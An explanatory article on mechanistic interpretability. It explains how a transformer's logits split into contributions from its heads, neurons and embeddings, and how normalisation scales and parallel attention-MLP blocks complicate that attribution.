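# Attributing a transformer's output to its components despite normalisation and parallel blocks

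## How a transformer's output is built as a sum of contributions

A transformer language model takes text and computes a score for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model family used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Attribution means working out how much each part of the model, such as an attention head or a neuron, raised or lowered one of these scores. It is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow.

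Each part of a transformer adds a vector to a running total, and the model computes its final scores from that total. This makes it look easy to divide the output among the parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of the whole architecture on this additive structure, and recent work such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still starts from it.

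### From tokens to logits

The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, $W_E$, which has one column per vocabulary item. The vector has from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later component adds its output.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel; GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head first computes how much weight to give each position. It multiplies the stream at the current position by a query matrix $W_Q$, multiplies the stream at every position up to the current one by a key matrix $W_K$, and takes dot products between the results. A softmax turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the stream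 at each of these positions by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream.

Software usually stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a large output matrix, which hides how separate the heads are. Elhage and colleagues split this matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs, so each head counts as a separate component.

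An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the stream with a vector of input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The output of this function is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Many recent models use a gated design, in which a neuron has two input vectors but still only one output vector (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*).

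The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, comes after the last layer and has one row $u_w$ for each vocabulary item $w$. The logit of $w$ is the dot product of $u_w$ with the final residual stream, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The sum, written out

Call the embedding vector $e$, the output of head $h$ at the last position $o_h$, and the output of MLP layer $m$ there $o_m$. Then

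$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_h o_h + \sum_m o_m$$

$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot x_{\text{final}} = u_w \cdot e + \sum_h u_w \cdot o_h + \sum_m u_w \cdot o_m$$

The second line uses only the rule that a dot product distributes over a sum. In a model with no normalisation it is exact: each logit is the sum of every component's dot product with the token's unembedding vector, with nothing left over. (Many models also add constant bias vectors. These join the sum as extra terms, and most papers leave them out of the equations.)

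The terms can be split further, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. An MLP layer's term is a sum over its neurons, in which neuron $i$ contributes its activation times $u_w \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i$, where $w^{\text{out}}_i$ is the neuron's output vector. A head's term is a sum over the positions it attends to, so we can calculate how much of the head's contribution came from, for example, the word "Mary" six tokens back.

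Suppose a model has a two-dimensional stream. The embedding is (1, 0), the only head adds (2, 1) and the only MLP layer adds (−1, 3), so the final stream is (2, 4). If the unembedding vector for "Mary" is (1, 1), her logit is 6, with 1 from the embedding, 3 from the head and 2 from the MLP. If the vector for "John" is (1, 0), his logit is 2, with 1 from the embedding, 2 from the head and −1 from the MLP.

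The head added the most to the "Mary" logit, but it added nearly as much to the "John" logit. For the difference between the two logits, the embedding contributes 0, the head 1 and the MLP 3, so the MLP did the most to favour "Mary" over "John". The difference is usually the better quantity to split, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. A component that raised all 50,000 logits by ten would add a lot to each one without changing the prediction.

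Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this logit difference a standard measure. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, with the rest going to other continuations, which the logit difference leaves out by design. Contributions can also be negative. Wang and colleagues found two heads in the last two layers that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

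### What it would mean to read the weights

Computing the contributions described so far requires running the model, because activations and attention weights depend on the text. The weight matrices, however, are the same for every text. If components affect each other only by adding to the stream and taking dot products with it, then multiplying the relevant weight matrices together should show how strongly any component connects to any other, regardless of the text.

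Elhage and colleagues gave the name virtual weights to these products. For two layers, the virtual weight is $W_I^{2} W_O^{1}$, the later layer's input weights times the earlier layer's output weights. The model stores no such matrix, but the two layers interact as if it joined them, however many layers lie in between. The simplest cases are these:

- From a neuron to the logits, $W_U w^{\text{out}}_i$ is a list with one number per vocabulary item. If the entry for "Obama" is 0.2, each unit of activation adds 0.2 to that logit, on any text.
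- From one neuron to a later one at the same position, $w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i$ is a single number. It gives the amount that each unit of activation in neuron $i$ adds to the input of neuron $j$, before $j$ applies its nonlinear function.
- From the embedding straight to the logits, $W_U W_E$ pairs each current token with each possible next one. Elhage and colleagues found that this product often captures pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

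An attention head needs two matrices, because the calculation of where it attends is separate from the calculation of what it moves:

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V \qquad\qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The output-value (OV) matrix maps the residual stream at an attended position to the head's contribution at the current one. The query-key (QK) matrix takes the streams at two positions and yields an attention score. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices expresses both in terms of tokens. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives how attending to each token affects each logit, and $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ gives the score between each pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of these tables has 2.5 billion entries.

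In a one-layer model with attention and no MLP, the tables describe the heads completely, and Elhage and colleagues could use them to find errors the heads make. For example, one head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither matrix has an entry for all three words together, so the weights alone are enough to show that the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

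Larger models are harder to analyse this way. The 2021 analysis covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If a head's attention weights are recorded and held fixed, the head becomes a linear map, and its matrices can be multiplied with those of the next component. A neuron's nonlinear function prevents this. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that a virtual weight covers only the stretch of residual stream between one component's write and a later component's read, so it leaves out the softmax and activation functions inside the components. A later head also reads the stream three times, for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier component has three separate virtual weights into it. Even the two-layer analysis needed a correction in 2023, when the team reported a software bug in its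 diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram showed more interaction than the original.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, tried to extend the vocabulary reading to every parameter of a full-sized model. A neuron's output vector is already in the residual stream's space, so multiplying it by the unembedding gives a list of tokens it promotes. For weights that read from the stream, they inserted the embedding matrix and its inverse into the dot product, which leaves the result unchanged, and took the weight's side of the product as its translation into vocabulary. In practice they used the transpose instead of a true inverse, because it worked better once they cut each list to its top tokens. They left out normalisation because, they argued, it changes an update's size but not its direction. That is reasonable for ranking tokens,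 but not for measuring a contribution to a logit, which depends on the update's size.

Dar and colleagues found one head in GPT-2 Medium that pairs "under" with "regime" and "on" with "behalf", and others that pair word fragments with whole names, but they picked these heads by hand from 384. Only about 5% of MLP neurons had input and output vectors whose top 100 tokens overlapped by at least 15%. As a harder test, they passed one model's internal states through vocabulary space into the last layers of another model trained to classify film reviews. Accuracy reached roughly 70% in 3 of 11 runs, but the other eight did not clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing.

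The method assumes that the middle of the network uses the same vector space as the output vocabulary, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists as the method's main limitation. A second difficulty is that one neuron often serves several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the plain matrix product on Gemma-2-2B, repeatedly taking a neuron's top tokens and setting them aside, and it did no better than chance. Their own method searches near the neuron's weight vector for directions that concentrate on a few tokens. They checked whether text matching a direction's description activated the neuron more than neutral text did. Between 46% and 71% of directions passed, depending on model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

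### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "What does this neuron do for the word 'Obama'?" could be about the weights, one prompt, or an experiment, and the answers can differ widely.

If the question is about the weights, the answer must hold on every input. The virtual weight does, but it doesn't show how often the neuron is active, or whether the text that activates it ever occurs. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone do not determine which mechanisms a model uses. They therefore score the link between two parts of the weights by multiplying the dot product by a measure of how strongly the two are active together on real text.

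Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a single weight has one short description that holds across the training distribution. They deleted weights one at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the deletion mattered, and tested the rule on fresh text. In two models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, 15% and 9.6% of the remaining weights passed, against 1.5% in a comparable ordinary model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose model. Simple statements that hold for every input look rare in ordinary models, at least for single weights.

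If the question is about one prompt, the neuron's contribution is its activation on that prompt times the virtual weight, which is one term of the sum above. A neuron with zero activation contributed nothing, even if its virtual weight is large.

The experimental version of the question is what would change if someone removed the neuron. Later components matter here because they read the altered stream and may respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states the distinction in terms of causal inference. The total effect of changing a component's output is the change in the logit when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. Without normalisation, replacing output $o$ with $o'$ has a direct effect of exactly $u_w \cdot (o' - o)$, whereas the total effect has no such formula.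 Setting a component's output to zero therefore has the direct effect of subtracting its term from the sum.

A component's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose one component writes a vector and a later one always writes the negative of whatever the first wrote. The first component's contribution may be large, yet removing it changes nothing, because the later component then writes zero. Conversely, a component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction, since only an attention head can carry its output to the position where the prediction is made, but the prediction may still depend on it.

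McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect on the output and the total effect of removing it, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, removal did less damage than the direct effect suggested. They had expected at least as much, since removal might also break whatever depended on the missing layer. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers that normally reduce the leading token's logit reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct ones.

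Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2 Small, where "backup" heads copy the correct name only after someone disables the heads that usually do it. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

Two features of real transformers complicate writing the logits as a sum of contributions from each component. First, modern transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and again before the unembedding, dividing it by a number that depends on all the components together. Second, some models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel on the same stream, which changes which components can influence which others.

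## What normalisation does to each contribution

Deep transformers train more stably when each layer's inputs stay in a steady range. In the usual arrangement, pre-normalisation, LayerNorm or RMSNorm keeps them there by acting on a copy of the residual stream, so the stream remains a plain sum. The components and the unembedding read the normalised copy instead of that sum.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

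For a residual stream $x$ with $d$ entries, the two operations are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r} \odot \gamma, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors that stay fixed after training. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The model computes the normalisation scale ($\sigma$ in the first formula, $r$ in the second) afresh at every token position, each time it normalises.

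Zhang and Sennrich introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) because they guessed that subtracting the mean did little for training. Without this step, their version performed about as well as LayerNorm on several tasks and cut running time by 7% to 64%. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama and most recent open models use RMSNorm.

### Folding everything except the division

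LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the scale, multiplies by the gain and adds the bias. All of these except the division are fixed linear operations or constants, so neighbouring weights can absorb them without changing the model's output.

The next layer multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix $W$. Multiplying entry by entry by the gain $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying by the diagonal matrix $\text{diag}(\gamma)$, so $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ can replace $W$ and the separate gain is no longer needed. The bias $\beta$ contributes a constant vector $W\beta$, which can be added to the layer's own bias.

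Centring, the subtraction of the mean, goes into the weights on the other side, those that write to the stream. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so subtracting the mean from each component's output has the same effect as subtracting it from the total. For a matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, the replacement is

$$V = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right) W$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. This subtracts from each column of $W$ its own mean. After the same treatment of the embedding, every output matrix and every output bias, the stream always has a mean of zero, and LayerNorm then gives the same result as RMSNorm. The model loses nothing, because LayerNorm was already discarding the mean every time a layer read the stream.

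Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, worked out when centring can be folded exactly in an arbitrary network by tracing back from the LayerNorm to whatever feeds it. Folding stays exact when branches are added together or multiplied by a number, but not when they are joined end to end or when a nonlinear function such as ReLU comes just before the LayerNorm. In a pre-normalised transformer, every component's last step before the stream is a linear map, so the folding is exact. Guo and colleagues used it to make models 2% to 12% faster without changing their predictions.

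The standard unembedding has no bias vector, so the last LayerNorm's $\beta$ can't be folded into it if the model must keep its usual format (*Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, 2026). This doesn't matter for attribution, because the analyst can add the constant $W_U\beta$ to the logits as a separate term.

With $u_w$ now including the gain, $c_w$ standing for the constant, and $o_c$ for the centred output of component $c$ (the embedding included), the logit of token $w$ is

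$$\text{logit}(w) = \frac{u_w \cdot x_{\text{final}}}{r} + c_w = \sum_c \frac{u_w \cdot o_c}{r} + c_w$$

This would be an exact sum of separate contributions if $r$ were a constant. Batch normalisation, an older method common in image models, takes its divisor from the current batch of examples during training, but at inference it uses fixed statistics gathered in training, so the divisor is constant. Guo and colleagues note that these statistics can be folded into the preceding linear layer. A transformer built with batch normalisation would therefore have virtual weights that hold on every input. Language models don't use batch normalisation because it performs worse in them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the statistics differing too much between training and inference.

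### Virtual weights up to a factor

All components share the same $r$ at a given token, so dividing by it preserves the signs and ratios of their contributions. If a head's dot product with the unembedding vector is twice an MLP layer's, its contribution after division is still twice as large. LayerNorm's output splits exactly into one term per input vector, provided every term uses the scale of the whole sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) calls this the "distributive law" of LayerNorm.

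The size of a contribution does depend on the text. A neuron whose virtual weight to "Obama" is 0.2 adds $0.2/r$ to that logit for each unit of activation, and $r$ differs from token to token and from prompt to prompt. Longer routes through the model pick up more factors:

- From one neuron to a later one, the virtual weight is $w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i$ divided by the scale at the later neuron's layer.
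- From a token's embedding through a head to the logits, the entry in $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is divided by two scales: the one at the attended position when the head reads it, and the final one at the position of the prediction.
- An attention score is also divided by two scales, one for each position. The current position's scale divides all of its scores alike, so it makes the attention sharper or flatter. The attended positions have different scales, so these can change which position scores highest.

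The factor can vary a great deal within a single prompt. Baroni and colleagues measured the length of the residual stream in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 text sequences. At the first token, the length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at the attention step of layer 3, and it typically ends up nearly ten times the length at other tokens. The scale is the length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and $\sqrt{d}$ is 32 in this model, so the scale rises from roughly 16 to 112. The same vector written to the first position therefore contributes about a seventh as much after the jump as before it.

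These large vectors occur alongside the attention sink, a pattern in which heads direct much of their attention to the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, 55% of heads give it at least 30% of their attention. The normalised vector they read there consists almost entirely of whatever caused the jump, since normalisation shrinks every other component's output at that position to almost nothing.

### How one component's output changes another's contribution

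The derivative of the normalised stream shows how a small change in one component's output spreads to the others. Leave out the gain and write $y_i = x_i / r$. Since $r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2$, the derivative of the scale is $\partial r/\partial x_j = x_j/(d r)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{r} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d r^3}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, this is the Jacobian of RMSNorm:

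$$J = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{d r^2}\right)$$

Zhang and Sennrich derived a matrix of the same form when analysing the gradients of RMSNorm. This form also holds for LayerNorm once centring is folded into the weights.

Suppose a component adds a small vector $\delta$ to the stream. The resulting change in a logit with unembedding vector $u$ is approximately

$$u \cdot J\delta = \frac{1}{r}\left(u \cdot \delta - (u \cdot x)\,\frac{x \cdot \delta}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)$$

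The first term is the component's own contribution at a fixed scale. The second term comes from rescaling everything already in the stream, so it grows with the existing dot product $u \cdot x$ and with the overlap between the new vector and the stream.

As a two-dimensional example, let the stream be (3, 4), where a head wrote (3, 0) and an MLP layer wrote (0, 4), and let the unembedding vector be (1, 0). The scale is $\sqrt{25/2} = 3.536$, so the logit is 3/3.536 = 0.849, all of it from the head. Suppose a third component then writes (0, 10). Its dot product with the unembedding vector is zero, so at a fixed scale it contributes nothing. But it changes the stream to (3, 14) and raises the scale to 10.12, which lowers the logit to 0.296. The head's contribution has fallen by 65% even though its output is unchanged.

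Conversely, a component that shortens the stream makes every other contribution larger. If the third component had written (0, −1), the stream would have been (3, 3), the scale 3 and the logit 1.

Suppose instead that the third component writes (3, 4), the same vector already in the stream. The total is (6, 8), the scale doubles, and the logit stays at 0.849. The Jacobian also shows that a small change along the stream's own direction has no effect, since $Jx = 0$. Yet if we divide the logit among the components, the third component receives half, or 0.424, even though removing it would not change the logit. The zero derivative along this direction also causes trouble for gradient-based attribution methods.

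The Jacobian is only reliable for small changes. For a write of (0, 0.1) it predicts a fall of 0.0136 in the logit, and the true fall is 0.0134. For (0, 10) it predicts a fall of 1.36, which would make the logit negative. No write orthogonal to the unembedding vector can do that, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. The Jacobian also predicts no change in the scale when the new vector is orthogonal to the stream, but a long vector does increase it, because

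$$\lVert x + \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2\,x \cdot \delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

and the last term remains even when the middle one is zero.

At the final normalisation, a larger scale makes the model less confident. Doubling the scale halves every difference between two logits (apart from the constants $c_w$) but leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. The average difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured between the two names would become 1.78, and odds of 35 to 1 would become about 6 to 1.

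### Neurons that work through the scale

Trained models make use of this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a group of neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Their output vectors are unusually long, but they raise or lower all logits by nearly the same amount, which by itself has almost no effect on the probabilities. Training penalised large weights, so these vectors would probably not have stayed long unless their length was useful. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because changing their activation changes the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens.

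Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's stream. The unembedding matrix gives these dimensions almost no direct effect on any logit. Like the write of (0, 10) above, the neurons' output makes the stream longer, so normalisation shrinks all the logits together.

To test this, they set each neuron's activation to its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final scale free to change and once with it frozen. These are last-layer neurons, so no later component could react. For 100 randomly chosen neurons the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of them the frozen-scale figure was only a small fraction of the other. (For whole attention heads the gap can be large too: Baroni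 and colleagues put the average error from freezing the scale at about half of the true effect.)

Entropy neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation scale accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain this gap, but they did not establish the cause. They found that training with dropout enlarges the set of ignored dimensions, which may encourage entropy neurons to form.

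The neurons seem to act as a hedge. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. Its role is clearest in repeated text, where the model can predict the next token very confidently. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first 100. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%.

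The neuron responds to induction heads, which detect that a passage is repeating and predict its continuation. When the researchers forced three of these heads, in the model's sixth and seventh layers, to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level on text without repetition. These heads therefore affect the model's confidence through the final scale, an effect that no virtual weight to the logits would reveal. Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the importance of the final scale by showing that the equivalent neurons in GPT-2 Medium have no effect once the normalisation is removed.

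### What LayerNorm adds to attention

Normalisation may also make some computations easier for attention layers. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, split LayerNorm into two geometric steps and argue that each helps attention in a different way. Centring projects every vector onto the plane orthogonal to the all-ones vector, and dividing by the scale gives all the vectors the same length, $\sqrt{d}$.

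Centring makes it easy for an attention head to attend to all positions equally. If a query points along the all-ones vector, its dot product with every centred vector is zero, so every position gets the same attention and the head takes a plain average. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 8 to find the most common token in a sequence, a task that an exact average solves. With centring, the model learned to point its queries along the all-ones vector. Without centring, it still learned the task but took three times as many training steps.

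Equal lengths also prevent keys from being "unselectable", the term Brody and colleagues use for a key that can never get the highest attention score, whatever the query. A key is unselectable if it is a weighted average of other keys, because attention scores are dot products and its score is therefore the same weighted average of theirs. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, so none of them can be an average of different ones. In a four-layer language model trained without the division, between 32% and 51% of keys in each layer were unselectable, compared with none when the model was trained with it.

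This model also had a width of only 8, and Brody and colleagues report that both effects are much weaker in larger models. In hundreds of dimensions, a vector is rarely an average of the others. The success of RMSNorm, which does no centring, is further evidence that large models don't need the first benefit.

Normalisation cancels any extra length, so a component cannot draw attention to a position just by making the vector there longer. It has to change the vector's direction.

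### Other places to put the normalisation

So far, normalisation has applied only to the copy of the stream that each layer reads. Many recent models add more normalisations or move them, and each brings another scale that depends on the data. The table's 2026 examples come mostly from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026), a catalogue of open models. $N$ stands for LayerNorm or RMSNorm and $F$ for an attention or MLP layer.

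| Placement | Update | Models from 2025 and 2026 | Scales to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer (pre-normalisation) | $x + F(N(x))$ | Llama-style models | Each layer's input scale and the final scale |
| After the layer, before adding | $x + N(F(x))$ | Olmo 3 | Each layer's output scale and the final scale |
| Before and after the layer | $x + N(F(N(x)))$ | Gemma 3 and 4, Arcee Trinity Large, Domyn Edge | Input and output scales and the final scale |
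| On queries and keys, combined with any of the others | $N(q) \cdot N(k)$ | Gemma 4, MiniMax's M2 series, Tencent's Hunyuan preview | A query scale and a key scale for each head and position |
| After adding (original post-norm) | $N(x + F(x))$ | Mostly research models | Every scale on the main path after the component |

The names for these designs are confusing. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2 because both normalise a layer's output, although OLMo 2 does not normalise the input. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) calls Olmo 3 "post-norm", the usual name for the original design in the last row. Normalising both a layer's input and its output is called either "sandwich norm" or "peri-norm". Whether the normalisation sits on the main path matters most for attribution. *SiameseNorm* (2026) sorts the designs by this criterion and counts peri-norm as a kind of pre-norm, because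 the stream is still a plain sum.

**Normalised outputs.** If a model normalises a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, each head's contribution depends on all the others in that layer, because the layer sums its heads' outputs and divides the total by its own scale. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid determined by the gain alone. When a head is removed, RMSNorm therefore rescales the sum of the remaining heads onto the same ellipsoid, so the layer's output doesn't shrink as it would without normalisation.

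Ignoring this scale can cause large attribution errors. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the attention output of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct among its heads and checks the total against the real output, where 1 is a perfect match. Ignoring the output normalisation gave 3.05. Multiplying each head's output by the gain and dividing by the observed scale gave 0.9999. Llama 3.1, which normalises only its inputs, gave 1.0008 without any correction.

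Norms on both sides have become common in 2026. Besides the models in the table, Raschka lists a 29.6-billion-parameter model from Meta, Aleph Alpha's German-English reasoning model and a 1.73-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the output gain in Trinity Large starts at one over the square root of the number of layers, which keeps each layer's addition small early in training. A larger Meta model is a mixture of experts, which replaces each MLP layer with many alternatives and uses only a few for each token. It also normalises every expert's output before combining them, so each active expert has its own scale.

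**Normalising queries and keys** changes where a head attends but not the values it moves. In a model with RMSNorm and no query bias, the query is a matrix times the normalised stream, so the stream's scale divides the whole query. Normalising the query cancels that scale and divides by the query's own length instead. The same happens to the keys. Tracing an attention score back to earlier components therefore requires freezing the query and key scales instead of the layer's input scale. The values still depend on the input scale. If the attention weights are held fixed, the query and key scales are not needed.

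The original transformer and BERT, a 2018 language model, normalise the residual stream itself after every addition. The stream is therefore no longer a plain sum, because each normalisation rescales everything written before it. BERT-base has 12 layers with two normalisations each, so a vector written by the first attention layer is normalised 24 times before the output. Each normalisation also applies its gain to the whole stream, so the virtual weight must include these gains too.

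Kobayashi and colleagues applied their exact split to one attention layer of BERT-base at a time to measure how much of each token's new vector comes from other tokens rather than the token itself. Attention weights alone suggest 97%. Counting the vector already in the stream reduces this to 22%, and including LayerNorm reduces it to 19%. LayerNorm's division scales both parts equally, so the last drop must come from its centring and gain.

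*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) shows that in post-normalisation, the normalisation's Jacobian, which describes its effect on small changes, multiplies the main path as well as the layer's own output, whereas in pre-normalisation it multiplies only the layer's output. The Jacobians compound with depth, which makes post-normalised models hard to train. Researchers are still trying to fix this. KEEL, one of the designs tested in *DepthBench* (2026), multiplies the stream by the total number of attention and MLP layers before adding the new output and normalising. A hybrid compared in *KiteNorm* (2026) normalises the main path only in the first quarter of the layers. An early component's output is multiplied by a new factor at each normalisation until the end of that quarter, then stays unchanged in the stream until the final scale.

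## What changes when attention and MLP run in parallel

The models described so far use serial blocks, in which each layer's MLP reads the residual stream after attention has written to it. Some models use parallel blocks instead, in which attention and the MLP read the same input and their outputs are added to the stream together. The MLP in a parallel block therefore cannot read the output of attention in the same layer. The stream is a plain sum in both cases, so the difference matters less for attribution than normalisation does.

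### The two blocks side by side

Let $x$ be the stream entering a layer and $y$ the stream leaving it, with $A$ for attention, $M$ for the MLP and $N$ for normalisation. A serial block computes

$$x' = x + A(N_1(x)), \qquad y = x' + M(N_2(x'))$$

and a parallel block computes

$$y = x + A(N(x)) + M(N(x))$$

Attention also reads the streams at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.

In a simple example without normalisation, the stream has a single entry, attention multiplies its input by 2, and the MLP multiplies its input by 3. If the stream starts at 1, attention adds 2 in either design. In the serial block, the MLP then reads 3 and adds 9, for a total of 12. In the parallel block, it reads 1 and adds 3, for a total of 6. The serial total is 6 higher because the MLP also multiplies the 2 that attention added by 3.

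In both designs, $y$ is the input plus attention's output plus the MLP's output. Adding this up over all layers gives the same sum as before, and each logit still splits into one term per component, each divided by the final scale.

The parallel block has simpler normalisation. A serial layer computes two scales at every token, and the second depends on attention's output. In a parallel layer, attention and the MLP read the same stream, so they share one scale. Counting the final normalisation, a 32-layer serial model has 65 scales per token and a parallel one has 33.

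### Where the design came from

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used parallel blocks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, to reduce communication between chips. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works. In large models, each weight matrix is split across several chips, so each chip computes only a partial result, and a step called an all-reduce adds these together. A serial block needs one all-reduce after attention and another after the MLP. In a parallel block, each chip adds its own two partial results first, so the block needs only one all-reduce. In the codebase behind GPT-J, this raised throughput by 15%, with loss curves similar to the serial design's early in training.

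GPT-J has one LayerNorm per layer, which feeds both attention and the MLP. Black and colleagues meant to copy this in their own 20-billion-parameter model, but an oversight in their code gave each half its own LayerNorm:

$$y = x + A(N_1(x)) + M(N_2(x))$$

They noticed too late to restart training. In later experiments with small models, the separate norms made no difference to performance.

A likely reason is that both norms receive the same vector, so they compute the same mean and scale and can differ only in their gains and biases. Folding moves the gains and biases into the neighbouring weights, after which the shared-norm and separate-norm versions have the same form. Attribution can therefore use the same scale for both norms in a parallel block.

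Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM adopted parallel layers in April 2022, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) compares PaLM with Megatron-Turing NLG, a serial model of nearly the same size, on the same 64 chips. PaLM took 10% to 15% less time in several of the tests. Some of that saving may come from PaLM's more efficient form of attention rather than its parallel layout.

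The research group EleutherAI then used the GPT-NeoX code to train Pythia, a 2023 family of open research models, so Pythia has parallel blocks with separate norms. Most open models since then, including Llama, are serial, but Cohere kept the parallel block in Command A (2025) and Tiny Aya (2026). Interpretability researchers mostly encounter the parallel design in GPT-J and Pythia, which they were still using in 2026.

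### Counting the paths

One way to compare the designs is to count the routes that information can take from the embedding to the output. Hold the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the MLP's nonlinear steps fixed, so that $A$ and $M$ become linear maps. The two blocks then expand to

$$\text{serial: } (I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA$$

$$\text{parallel: } I + A + M$$

where $I$ stands for passing straight through. A serial layer offers four routes: skip both halves, go through attention, go through the MLP, or go through attention and then the MLP. A parallel layer lacks the last of these. Over 32 layers that makes $4^{32}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ paths, against $3^{32}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$. The parallel model has roughly 10,000 times fewer.

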